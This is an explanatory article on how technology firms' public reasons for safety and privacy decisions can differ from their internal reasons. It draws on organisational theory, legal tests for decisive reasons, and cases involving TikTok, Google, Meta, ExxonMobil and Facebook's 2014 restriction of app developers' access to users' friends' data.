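# Gaps between public rationales and internal reasons in technology firms' safety decisions

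## Stated reasons, internal reasons and the gap between them

Technology firms usually give a reason when they change a product or a safety practice, whether in a blog post, an interview, a regulatory filing or testimony before a legislature. A lawsuit, a leak or an official inquiry may later reveal the emails, memos and test results behind the decision, which outsiders can compare with the stated reason. Sometimes these documents support the stated reason. In other cases they show a motive the firm never mentioned, or don't mention the one it gave.

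TikTok's time limit for teenagers is an example. *New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023) announced a 60-minute daily default for users under 18, under a heading about helping teenagers manage their time. But according to court papers reported on in *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), staff judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok responded that the Kentucky attorney general's complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes.

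A *public rationale* is the reason a firm gives outsiders for a decision. An *internal reason* is a consideration that the people who made the decision recorded or acted on inside the firm. TikTok's public rationale was helping teenagers, and according to Kentucky, public trust was an internal reason. A company can want both, and a safety tool that works may well earn trust. A *decisive reason* is one without which the decision would have gone the other way. A measure of success doesn't establish which reason was decisive. One would need to know what TikTok would have done with a tool that helped teenagers but got no press, or with one that got press but didn't help them.

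### How a public rationale can fall short

An invented messaging company stops outside apps from reading its users' contact lists. In most versions of the story, it says it did so to protect privacy.

| Kind of gap | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False reason | The public rationale played no part in the decision | Nobody who decided had thought about privacy; they wanted to cripple a rival app |
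| Partial reason | The public rationale was real but leaves out a decisive reason | Privacy worried the executives, but they would have kept access open if the rival had not been growing |
| Vague reason | The public rationale is accurate but too general to show what happened | The company says only that it wanted "a better experience" |
| After-the-fact reason | Staff prepared the justification once the decision had been made | Engineers cut access in March, and in April a lawyer works up the privacy case |
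| No reason given | The firm acts and explains nothing | The apps stop working one morning and the company declines to comment |

A *pretext* is a false or after-the-fact reason that a firm gives in order to hide the decisive one.

Firms write nearly every announcement after the decision, so a late date alone doesn't make a reason after-the-fact. A reason is after-the-fact if nobody weighed it before the decision. It can still become a real reason later. If the company reviews the change a year on and keeps it because it has reduced data theft, privacy is then a reason for keeping the change, even though it played no part in the original decision.

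A public rationale is partial only if it omits a decisive reason. Leaving out minor considerations does no harm. Partial rationales are hard to detect because every sentence in the announcement may be true. Vague ones are even harder to disprove. Almost any change to a messaging app could count as an attempt at a better experience, so internal emails are unlikely to contradict that claim.

### Why a firm rarely has one reason

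Large decisions usually involve several people, who may not agree on the reasons for them. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates this with a case borrowed from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first court used inadmissible evidence, or if someone forced the appellant to confess. Judge A accepts only the first ground, judge B only the second, and judge C neither. Two of the three therefore vote for a retrial, even though each ground has the support of only one judge.

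Three executives of the messaging company could be in the same position as the judges. One wants to close the contact lists for privacy, another wants to hurt the rival, and the third sees no case for closing them. The company closes them by two votes to one. If the executives were then asked whether the group acted for privacy, a majority would say no, and a majority would also say no if asked whether it acted to hurt the rival. The communications staff would still have to give a public reason for the change.

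The problem also arises outside the courts, where, as Pettit observed, people often back the same position "for reasons of their own" that only partly overlap. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List also proved an impossibility theorem. It shows, roughly, that a group that settles each question by adding up its members' views on it risks contradicting itself, and can restore consistency only by adopting some view that most of its members reject. The executives are in that position. Any definite reason they announce will be one that two of them did not share, even if nobody acted dishonestly.

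When a chief executive has the last word, that person's reasons count for more than other people's. But chief executives mostly choose among proposals written by others, who have their own motives. A manager who wants a change for its revenue may argue for it on privacy grounds because that is what persuades the boss, so an internal memo can be as much a piece of advocacy as a press release.

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argued that companies and similar bodies are agents over and above the people who compose them. On this view, a firm can have reasons of its own. In Pettit's later account, *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the members of such a group authorise a voice, which may belong to one spokesperson or come out of a procedure. When that voice declares that the group holds a belief or intention, it establishes that attitude rather than reporting one the group already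 had, because the members have accepted that they will act accordingly.

A public rationale is partly a commitment, which the firm can break, and partly a report on a past event, which can be wrong. "We will not sell your contacts" seems to be mainly a commitment. "We did this for privacy" is much more of a report, since nothing a spokesperson says today can change why three executives made a decision last month.

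### Talk and action in separate hands

Even when the executives agree, communications staff usually write the announcement and lawyers cut it, and neither group has necessarily attended the meeting. Organisation theorists described this kind of separation long before social media existed. Brunsson (1986) argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* that an organisation facing demands it cannot all satisfy may answer some with talk, some with decisions and some with what it produces. One of the cases is a Swedish city that could afford only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the vote, they ranked the school next to last, and the following year the city built a town hall instead.

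In Brunsson's view, none of this requires any individual to be inconsistent, because departments with some independence can produce the talk, the decisions and the products separately. The Swedish city is an odd example, since the same politicians drew up both lists. A technology firm is a better one, because its policy team can sincerely promise restraint while its growth team, equally sincere, ships a feature that requires the opposite.

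Brunsson also described how administrators who have done something, or badly want to, persuade the politicians above them to adopt a decision that describes it. He called this legitimation, and it explains after-the-fact reasons fairly well, as when a product team launches a product and then asks the policy team for a justification.

In a later book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, Brunsson makes the bolder claim that organisations compensate for their actions with contradictory decisions, and vice versa. If that holds for companies, loud public concern for privacy might go along with weaker protection. The support for applying it to companies is thin. The 1986 article drew on Swedish local governments, which have to please voters with opposite wishes, and it offered the compensation idea with a "maybe". Still, the claim is a reason not to treat how much a firm talks about safety as evidence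 of its priorities.

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) had already made a related argument about formal structure, meaning an organisation's departments, job titles and written policies. Organisations adopt many of these because courts, insurers and the public expect them, then let daily work diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Their examples include safety departments, safety programmes and no-smoking signs. The signs help a firm avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. After a plan fails, managers can use an economic analysis that nobody has read to show that they were prudent. Decoupled organisations also keep their goals ambiguous (hospitals promise treatment rather than cures), and this probably explains some of the vague reasons they give.

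Meyer and Rowan argued that staff and outsiders alike assume everyone is acting in good faith, and that the confidence this generates is "in no way fraudulent". Their paper is theoretical and offers hypotheses for others to test. It describes a range from firms whose output buyers can easily judge to organisations whose results are hard to appraise, with the loosest ties between structure and activity in the latter. A technology firm has features of both, since it can count revenue to the dollar but nobody can easily say how much safer an app has become for a fourteen-year-old. On this theory, a technology firm's words and conduct should differ most on safety.

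Structure doesn't excuse everything. An executive who knows the decisive reason, and approves an announcement that omits it, has made a choice.

### Testing whether a reason was decisive

The test for a decisive reason is whether the decision would change if that reason were removed and everything else stayed the same. Lawyers call this but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 ruling on job discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court majority described it as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

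Suppose the messaging company scores every proposed change and adopts those that get at least 4 points. Closing the contact lists gets 2 points for privacy and 5 for revenue. Revenue is decisive, because the change would pass on its revenue points alone but fail on its privacy points alone. Privacy is still a real reason, since the company weighed it and it raised the total. If the company presents the change purely as a privacy measure, the reason it gives is true but incomplete.

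If privacy and revenue instead earn 3 points each and the threshold rises to 5, both reasons are decisive, because the total is 6 and removing either leaves only 3. A company that mentions only privacy has named a decisive reason, but its account is still partial because it omits the other. The Supreme Court noted that events often have several but-for causes. *Because of Bostock*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the usual American test for pretext in employment cases overlooks that a lawful and an unlawful reason can both be decisive.

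The three executives are a case of this kind. If the first were convinced that privacy is not at stake, or the second that the rival is harmless, the vote of two to one for closing the lists would become two to one against. Each reason is therefore decisive for the company, even though two of its three executives reject it.

The test has a known weakness when either of two reasons would be enough on its own, a situation called overdetermination. If privacy and revenue score 5 points each and the threshold is back at 4, removing either one still leaves enough points for the change, so neither counts as decisive. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, gives the example of a firing squad in which two bullets hit a man at the same moment. Each is enough to kill him, so he would have died even if one had missed. One way around the problem is to remove both reasons together,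 which brings the score to 0 and shows that the pair mattered.

A firm that admits to a commercial motive and adds that it would have acted anyway is also claiming overdetermination. The claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence, such as an earlier occasion when the firm made the same choice without expecting to make money from it.

Real firms seldom keep scores like these, and some considerations can't be added up as scores. A lawyer's warning may block a change however much money it would make. But staff sometimes write down what would make them reconsider a decision, and that is about as close to a threshold as an outsider is likely to find. For example, Kentucky alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of its time limit if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

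### Why the reason matters as well as the outcome

If the contact lists are safer, users gain whatever the executives' motives were, so motives are largely irrelevant to the change already made. They matter for predicting what the company will do next. In the first set of numbers, revenue was decisive and the threshold was 4. Suppose the company now considers deleting old location data, which is worth 2 for privacy and nothing for revenue. That scores 2 and fails. It then considers scanning messages to target advertisements, which is worth 5 for revenue and minus 1 for privacy. That scores 4 and passes. A customer who concluded from the earlier announcement that privacy decided such things would have predicted both decisions wrongly.

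Outsiders constantly make forecasts of this sort, and they have some basis for it. On Pettit's account, a company differs from a crowd that happens to act together because it pursues its goals across changing circumstances, so creditors, customers and workers can rely on its commitments. The strongest form of commitment is a pledge, in which the company gives up even the excuse that it changed its mind. A company commits itself to less when it gives a public rationale, but people read the rationale as a guide to what the company will hold on to when conditions change.

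How badly the announcement misleads them depends on how each reason scored. If the threshold is 5 and privacy and revenue each scored 5, the protection would survive a collapse in revenue, and an announcement that mentioned only privacy would still be a fairly reliable guide to what the company will do. If each scored 3, the case for the protection fails without the revenue. Staff turnover can have the same effect. If the executive who cared about privacy leaves and the successor does not care, the company would vote two to one the other way on the same question, even though the old announcement is still on its website.

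## How internal reasons come to light and what the records can prove

Nobody outside a company sees scores like these. Outsiders work from the documents available to them, each chosen by an opposing lawyer, a departing employee, a director, or the company itself. What a document can prove about a decision depends partly on who chose it and how many documents they had to choose from.

### From 48 million pages to 142

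The largest sets of internal documents come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In a letter to the committee that drafts the rules for U.S. federal civil cases, Microsoft (2011) described how it handles an average case. Once the company expects a dispute, it orders about 45 employees to keep their files and sets its servers to preserve their mailboxes. If the case goes ahead, paralegals collect files from only about 12 of those employees. Software then removes duplicates and filters by date and search term, which eliminates nearly 95% of that material. Lawyers read the rest, take out privileged documents and hand over about 22% of what they read.

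In pages, that came to 48,431,250 preserved, 12,915,000 collected, 645,750 reviewed, 141,450 produced and 142 used. These figures are estimates. The first four are converted from gigabytes at a flat 61,500 pages per gigabyte, and the last is based on a Northwestern University survey, which found that litigants use about one in a thousand produced pages as evidence. Microsoft was also lobbying for narrower duties to preserve documents, so it had an interest in stressing the waste.

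The sequence matters more than the exact numbers. The company's own staff and lawyers first select which documents to produce, though the opponent can negotiate search terms and ask a judge to intervene. The opponent then picks the most damaging pages from what it receives. Either side's selection can leave out the decisive reason. Suppose the lawyers in a case against the messaging company agree to search for "privacy" and "contacts", but its executives always called the plan "Fence". The search may then miss the most revealing emails, even though no one meant to hide them.

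The public sees only a small part of what the opposing party in a lawsuit receives. Judges commonly let the parties mark documents as confidential, so outsiders must wait for a trial or for a judge to unseal the exhibits. If the parties settle first, most of the material never becomes public.

The TikTok records surfaced because state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. Fourteen of them investigated the company for more than two years under confidentiality agreements, then blacked out long passages in their complaints of October 2024. Allyn explained in *Lawsuit documents reveal what TikTok executives know about app's effect on teenagers* that the states did this at TikTok's request. In Kentucky's complaint, however, the black bars covered the text without removing it, and Sylvia Goodman of Kentucky Public Radio was able to read a hidden passage by copying it and pasting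 it elsewhere.

About 30 pages came to light this way. The attorney general's office then filed an emergency motion, and a state judge sealed the entire complaint, including the parts that had been public. A TikTok spokesman told Allyn and colleagues that it was highly irresponsible to publish material under seal. Most of the hidden passages summarized internal studies and messages, so readers saw only what Kentucky's lawyers had selected from a much larger collection.

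### Privileged documents

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It doesn't protect a business discussion just because a lawyer was sent a copy. The company's own lawyers are the first to decide which documents qualify, and the other side can't read the ones they withhold, which makes the privilege easy to abuse.

In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the U.S. Justice Department argued that Google had told employees to copy a lawyer on business emails, add a privilege label and include a generic request for advice. The lawyers often didn't reply, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising,'*. Amit Mehta, the judge in the case, later found that Google's outside lawyers had at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged.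 The lawyers handed over these records after a review concluded that the privilege didn't apply, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*.

In a consumer-protection suit against Meta, the District of Columbia argued that a firm that discusses a subject in public loses the right to keep its lawyers' messages about it secret. Meta had handed over four documents in which its researchers relayed lawyers' advice about studies of teenage users, then demanded their return as privileged. The District pointed to a 2021 interview in which Meta's president of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then buries it when the implications are unwelcome. It argued that Meta couldn't deny this publicly and also use privilege to hide evidence to the contrary.

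Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, in the October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, rejected the argument that a company waives privilege by making a public statement on the same topic as its legal advice. To waive it, the company would have had to disclose the advice itself, or reveal part of it to gain an advantage in litigation. She applied the same reasoning to researchers' testimony that, the District said, contradicted their own messages. A firm can therefore give a public rationale for a decision and withhold its lawyers' messages about that decision.

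Williams ordered Meta to produce the four documents anyway, under the crime-fraud exception. This exception removes the privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, as Williams read the precedents, other misconduct at odds with the basic premises of the court system. She found only probable cause, and in a footnote she left open whether Meta had engaged in misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's response that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

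Courts have disagreed about such documents. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, according to the U.S. Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026). The appeals court held only that the order was not a clear and indisputable error, and did not decide whether it was correct.

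### Chats that Google deleted

From 2008, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and it continued to do so after receiving notice to preserve evidence for the search case. It also ran a training programme called Communicate with Care and advised staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", as well as metaphors of war, sport, winning and losing. Mehta's ruling, as quoted by ABA Journal, said Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He was not surprised that the case lacked the blatant messages of earlier antitrust trials.

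Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* compares three federal judges' criticisms of how Google handled evidence. James Donato, in a case about Google's app store, found that the company had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He chose a permissive adverse inference instruction, which tells jurors that they may, but need not, assume the lost chats would have hurt Google. Leonie Brinkema, in a case about advertising technology, said Google had systematically disregarded the rules against destroying evidence and thought this might well deserve sanctions. Mehta imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without assuming anything about the chats, but he warned that the company "may not be so lucky" in the next case.

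An adverse inference can help decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't show why Google made a particular decision. Some of the lost chats may have supported Google's account.

Firms other than Google also worry about what their staff write. In a brief against the D.C. order, the U.S. Chamber cited a 2023 guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some coaching is reasonable, because engineers exaggerate and a joke can look terrible in court. But as coaching becomes more effective, outsiders can conclude less from a clean record.

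### Whistleblowers, commissioned inquiries and leaks

An employee who copies documents before leaving bypasses the company's lawyers. Frances Haugen did this at Facebook in 2021 and passed the material to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and journalists. Whistleblowers can copy only what their own accounts can open, which at many firms includes research reports and team discussions but not the chief executive's mailbox or the board's minutes. They also tend to have made up their minds about the company by the time they start copying. Their collections therefore often contain plenty of evidence of what the staff knew but little about why the people in charge decided as they did. Regulators who receive the documents, unlike journalists, can demand the missing ones.

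In a board-commissioned inquiry, a company's directors order and pay for an investigation, usually by a law firm. Such an inquiry can get evidence that whistleblowers have trouble getting, because the directors can tell executives to sit for interviews and give investigators access to their mail. But the directors also decide what the inquiry examines, the interviews are seldom under oath, and the board usually decides how much of the findings to release. Cruise, the self-driving car company, published its lawyers' report on how it had handled a 2023 accident, whereas OpenAI released only a summary of the review that the law firm WilmerHale carried out after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. If a summary doesn't mention a reason, readers can't tell whether the lawyers looked for it and found no sign of it or were never asked to look.

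Leaks depend on who is willing to talk. People who lost an argument inside a company have more reason to call a reporter than those who won it, so leaked accounts of a decision probably favour its opponents. Reporters and editors then choose what to publish. A careful newsroom looks for a second source and puts the claims to the company before publishing, but readers don't see the reporter's notes or the source's motives. Leaks can appear within days of a decision, though, while court records may take years, and a leak sometimes prompts the lawsuit or inquiry that produces the internal documents.

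### Grades of evidence

The grade of evidence is how well the available material establishes an internal reason. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What it consists of | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | A judge or jury settles a disputed fact after hearing both sides | The court answers the legal question before it, which may not be why the firm acted |
| Contemporaneous decision record | Minutes, a memo or messages that the deciders wrote or used while deciding | The writers may have had an audience in mind, including a future court |
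| Sworn testimony | A participant answers questions under penalty of perjury | Witnesses forget, and many have something to protect |
| Anonymous account | Someone describes the decision to a reporter and stays unnamed | Nobody can cross-examine the source |
| Inference | An outsider reasons from timing, incentives or conduct | Other explanations may fit equally well |

This order is only a starting point. Two anonymous accounts from people who were present when a decision was made can be stronger evidence than a memo by someone who was absent. Witnesses also deserve more belief when they testify against their own interest.

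Documents with a court's name on the front page also differ in how much they prove. Mehta's statements about Google's chats are findings after a trial. Williams's order against Meta looks like a finding, but its standard was probable cause, which is well below what a trial requires. A complaint contains no findings. The quotations from TikTok documents in Kentucky's complaint are good evidence that somebody at TikTok wrote those words, but much weaker evidence of what part the documents played in any decision, because the lawyers who chose them were trying to win a case.

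### Employees' remarks and decision documents

Suppose an engineer at the messaging company writes in a chat, "privacy, sure, we all know this is about killing the rival". News coverage of the case will quote the message widely, but it shows only that one engineer held this view. The engineer may have been guessing. The message would be much stronger evidence of the company's reasons if the engineer had helped make the decision or had learned the motive from someone who did.

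Now suppose the three executives met to discuss a two-page memo that recommends closing the contact lists, estimates how many users the rival would lose and doesn't mention privacy. The executives had the memo in front of them when they voted, and it concerns only this decision, so it is useful evidence even if a reporter might find it dull. Similarly, many American judges in discrimination cases give little weight to "stray remarks", meaning comments by people who didn't make the decision or comments unrelated to it.

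A decision document can also mislead. It may have been written to argue for one side, and an executive who voted for privacy may have had privacy in mind even if the document doesn't mention it. It shows what the deciders considered together but leaves some doubt about what motivated each of them.

Remarks by junior staff are better evidence of knowledge than of motive. If the engineer had written that the contact lists were leaking data, the message would prove that someone at the firm knew about the leak. Proving that the executives knew would require tracing the warning up to them.

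### Testing the "cherry-picked" reply with numbers

Companies often respond to damaging quotations by accusing their critics of cherry-picking, as TikTok did. The accusation is sometimes right, and readers can use simple arithmetic to tell when it is.

If 1 in 10,000 documents reads badly even at an honest firm, because people joke, vent and write carelessly, a search through 100,000 documents will turn up about 10 bad ones. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 99.995%. If a dishonest firm writes such documents five times as often, the same search there will turn up about 50. Since a search of either firm is practically certain to find at least one damaging quotation, an outsider can learn almost nothing from a single one about whether the firm is honest.

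Microsoft reports producing 141,450 pages in an average case. At the same rate per page, about 14 of them would be bad. An opponent could use those to fill a tenth of the 142 pages of evidence, even if Microsoft had behaved perfectly.

Evidence distinguishes the two firms only if it is much more likely at one than at the other. The table compares four findings, and its last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the finding at the dishonest firm divided by its chance at the honest one. The first three rows follow from the rates above, while the percentages in the last row are further assumptions.

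| Finding | Honest firm | Dishonest firm | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 bad document in 100,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| At least 8 | 78% | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| At least 20 | 0.35% | almost 100% | about 290 |
| The approval memo omits the public rationale | 10% | 60% | 6 |

Multiplying the ratio by the odds one would have given beforehand gives the new odds of dishonesty. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance of dishonesty at 56% after eight bad quotations and over 99% after twenty, so the "cherry-picked" reply gets much weaker as the quotations pile up. But the calculation assumes that the documents are independent, and real ones often aren't. One angry employee can write twenty bad messages in a week, and these should count as little more than one.

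The approval memo, by contrast, can't be cherry-picked from 100,000 documents, because each decision has only one and a searcher can name it before seeing any of the files. If the firm is equally likely beforehand to be honest or dishonest, and the memo gives the public rationale 90% of the time at an honest firm and 40% at a dishonest one, then a memo that leaves out the rationale raises the chance of dishonesty from 50% to 86%. A memo that includes it raises the chance of honesty from 50% to 69%.

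Other documents of this sort include notes on what would make the firm reconsider, successive drafts of an announcement (especially if someone deleted a reason between drafts), and instructions to staff about what to say if a journalist asks for the real reason. An honest firm would rarely write an instruction to conceal a reason, however many documents it has.

Coaching weakens all these tests. If the dishonest firm's staff learn to put the public rationale into every approval memo, the chance that it is missing might fall from 60% to 15%. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 6 to 1.5, so a missing rationale would be weak evidence of dishonesty, and a memo that included the rationale would be even weaker evidence of honesty.

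A company that says its critics took a document out of context usually has the context in its own files, and it could release the rest of the email thread or the memo that executives actually read. It may have good reasons to refuse, such as trade secrets, a court order or a pending trial. Until someone produces the context, however, outsiders can't check the company's reply or the accusation.

### Coding every document: the ExxonMobil study

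Another answer to cherry-picking is to classify every available document by the same rules. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, after journalists had used internal papers to accuse the oil company of misleading people about climate change. ExxonMobil had replied that the allegations rested on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", put some of the papers online and challenged the public to read them all.

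Supran and Oreskes, of Harvard's history of science department, took up the challenge with 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" from *The New York Times*, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces. ExxonMobil had offered 22 of the internal papers. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans, cast doubt on this, did both or took no position. They also coded what each document said about whether warming is serious and solvable. One author coded everything. As a check, both independently coded a random 36 documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

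Doubt about global warming was reasonable in 1980, so the authors' coding rules made allowances for a document's date. In documents up to 1990, they excused doubts that warming was real, and in documents up to 1995, they excused doubts that humans were causing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion in those years.

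Among the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal papers (16 of 20) and 83% of the peer-reviewed ones (39 of 47) acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials (3 of 26) did, while 81% (21 of 26) expressed doubt. The advertorials were also more likely to cast doubt on solutions (64%, compared with 9% of the internal papers). Twenty-four of the other documents mentioned the risk that climate limits would leave fossil fuels unburned and worthless, but no advertorial did.

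The 80% depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal papers plainly acknowledge human-caused warming, 11 are mixed and 4 express doubt. All but two of the internal papers are also older than the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the headline comparison is partly between earlier and later decades. The peer-reviewed papers make a fairer comparison, because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials and contradicted them. But those papers were public, so they show that the company misled newspaper readers by telling them something different from what it told scientists, not that it kept its views secret.

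Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and had blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged in 1999. He also cited a negative review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so there were few to examine. They had missed some relevant ones, however, and their *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) widened the analysis to 1,448 advertisements, which they said strengthened the original result. They also pointed out that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review for use against lawsuits, which Swarup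 had not disclosed. Her hiring is relevant, but it doesn't make the review's criticisms wrong.

The objection about the two companies is more serious. Much of the internal material that the 2017 article quotes comes from Exxon, while its most striking advertisement, from 1997, is Mobil's. If Exxon's scientists knew something and Mobil's advertisements denied it, neither company had contradicted itself. In response, Supran and Oreskes pointed to a 1983 Mobil status report, which discussed warming of 1.7 to 3.3 °C if carbon dioxide doubled and the possibility of restrictions on fossil fuels. The same report noted considerable scientific uncertainty. It shows that Mobil had the information 14 years before the 1997 advertisement, but not whether the people who approved the advertisement had read it. Supran and Oreskes also argue that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both companies, which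 concerns who should answer for the advertisements rather than what Mobil's staff knew.

The percentages measure the gap between what a company knew and what it told the public, but they don't show why it advertised as it did. To explain motive, the 2017 article relies on planning documents, including an Exxon communications plan that by 1988–89 aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Because staff wrote such a plan to guide the company's public statements, it is stronger evidence of motive than the whole table of codes.

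### Why lawsuits can't show how often gaps occur

Coding all the documents prevents selective quotation, but it doesn't correct for how the companies were selected. Supran and Oreskes studied ExxonMobil because people had already accused it. Lawsuits have the same problem, since somebody has to suspect a firm and think a case is worth the money before a court opens the firm's files.

Court files alone can't show how often technology firms give misleading reasons for their safety decisions. Suppose firms make 1,000 such decisions in a year and give misleading reasons for 100 of them. Lawsuits open the files on 20 of those 100 and on 9 of the other 900. Outsiders who study these 29 decisions find misleading reasons in 69% of them, although the true rate is 10%. If firms instead gave misleading reasons for 400 decisions, and lawsuits opened the files on 20 of those and on 9 of the other 600,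 outsiders would still find 69%, although the true rate would be 40%. To estimate the true rate, they would need to know how likely each kind of decision is to end in court, and the files don't contain that information.

The course of a lawsuit distorts the record further. Plaintiffs may drop a case when the documents are unremarkable, which removes honest decisions from the record. Dishonest decisions also drop out, because a firm with damaging documents has good reason to settle before trial. Privilege and deleted chats hide some gaps even in cases that reach trial. Nobody can say which of these effects is largest, so it isn't clear whether the litigated cases make firms look better or worse than they are.

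Court records can establish that a kind of gap exists and how it arose in a particular firm. Estimating how common it is would require a random sample of decisions, including decisions by firms that nobody has accused of anything, and the full file on each.

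## Privacy and security as reasons for commercial decisions

Facebook once made much the same decision as the invented messaging company. In the early years of its app platform, anyone who signed up for an app could give its developer information about all their Facebook friends, including those who had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced rules to end this, and a year later it cut off the data. Facebook presented itself as a champion of privacy, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Wielded User Data to Reward and Punish Rivals, Emails Show* (2018).

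The privacy problem was real. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, one survey app obtained data on 50 million people and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

The internal documents come from a lawsuit against Facebook by Six4Three, whose app Pikinis searched for bikini photos and stopped working when Facebook ended its access to data about users' friends. Six4Three obtained Facebook's emails in discovery, and a California court sealed them. In 2018 a committee of the British Parliament compelled Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, to hand them over while he was in London, and published about 250 pages. The journalist Duncan Campbell later obtained nearly 7,000 pages and shared them with several news organisations.

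### How Facebook sorted the apps

By August 2012 Mike Vernal, a Facebook vice-president, was briefing senior staff on a plan to show apps only those friends who also used the same app. Competitors would need a formal deal to use the platform, and every developer would have to send equivalent data back to Facebook. In November Vernal was preparing to announce the plan, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told him to hold the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *How Facebook's 'Switcheroo' plan concealed scheme to kill popular apps*. Staff came to call the project PS12N, apparently short for "platform simplification".

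In a 2012 email, Zuckerberg accepted that Facebook probably leaked information to developers, but he couldn't think of a case where the data had passed from one developer to another and "caused a real issue for us". He had considered the privacy risk and thought it small. In another email that year, he wrote that helping developers build social apps might be "good for the world but it's not good for us" unless people also shared back to Facebook.

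Paul and Hosenball (2019) reported in *Facebook executives planned 'switcharoo' on data policy change* that in 2013 an executive described sorting apps into existing competitors, possible future competitors and developers whose business models suited Facebook's. Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, who worked on partnerships, listed 40,000 apps that used friends' data. His manager wanted them grouped by their value to Facebook, with a separate group for apps of little value that "could cause a PR storm if we turned them off".

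A draft presentation from January 2014 estimated that the changes would affect 27,000 apps. It predicted slower growth for messaging, contact and gifting apps, some of which competed with Facebook's own products. These predictions appeared under the heading "Casualties", alongside a warning that good apps such as Venmo would suffer. This makes the slower growth look more like a side effect than an aim, so the sorting by competitive threat is better evidence of motive.

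Facebook also traded access. Papamiltiadis proposed that developers spend at least $250,000 on its app advertising service or lose their data permissions, though he worried that this would favour companies with deep pockets. Computer Weekly describes this figure only as a proposal. But Paul and Hosenball report that developers in the third group could regain access by buying mobile advertising or sharing their own data, under contracts called "Private Extended API Agreements". (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program requests data from another.)

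After the cut-off, Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft were among the companies with special access to friends' data, while most smaller apps had none, according to EFF. Bernard Hogan, an Oxford academic, lost the two apps he used for research on social networks. He then noticed that Tinder could still show its users which friends they had in common.

Facebook's treatment of Vine, Twitter's video app, is a useful comparison because it predates the general restriction. When Vine launched in January 2013 with a tool for finding Facebook friends, an employee suggested shutting off its access. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Competition alone seems to have been enough reason for the decision.

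### The "Switcharoo Plan"

Facebook originally meant to announce the restrictions at F8, its 2014 developer conference. As the date approached, executives worried that the bad news would overshadow Zuckerberg's speech. Ilya Sukhar, the head of developer products, proposed giving a cheerful speech and announcing the "bad stuff" after the conference. By February, he and Zuckerberg had instead decided to make user trust a main theme of F8 and announce the restrictions at the same time.

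Facebook packaged the data restrictions with a new login system that gave people more control over their privacy, though Paul and Hosenball describe the two as unrelated. One executive wrote that a story about quality and user experience could provide "a good umbrella" for removing APIs. Another invited colleagues to review the "Switcharoo Plan", which would let them "tell a story that makes sense". A month earlier, the same executive had worried about the perception that Facebook couldn't keep its story together.

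The plan's name may not be a confession, although it sounds like one. Paul and Hosenball write only that some executives "appeared" to use the name for the privacy explanation, and according to Computer Weekly, the switch was at first a change of timing. The "umbrella" email is stronger evidence, because its author was choosing an explanation for restrictions that staff had been planning since 2012.

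Sukhar himself had complained bitterly about the loss of friends' data. His colleague Kevin Lacker mocked an internal document for saying that Facebook's philosophy was to share data only when the user wants to, since the company had done otherwise for seven years. Bryan Klimt, an engineer, called the change a "protectionist grab". All three had reason to follow the project closely, but Klimt was partly repeating rumours, and none of them seems to have made the decision.

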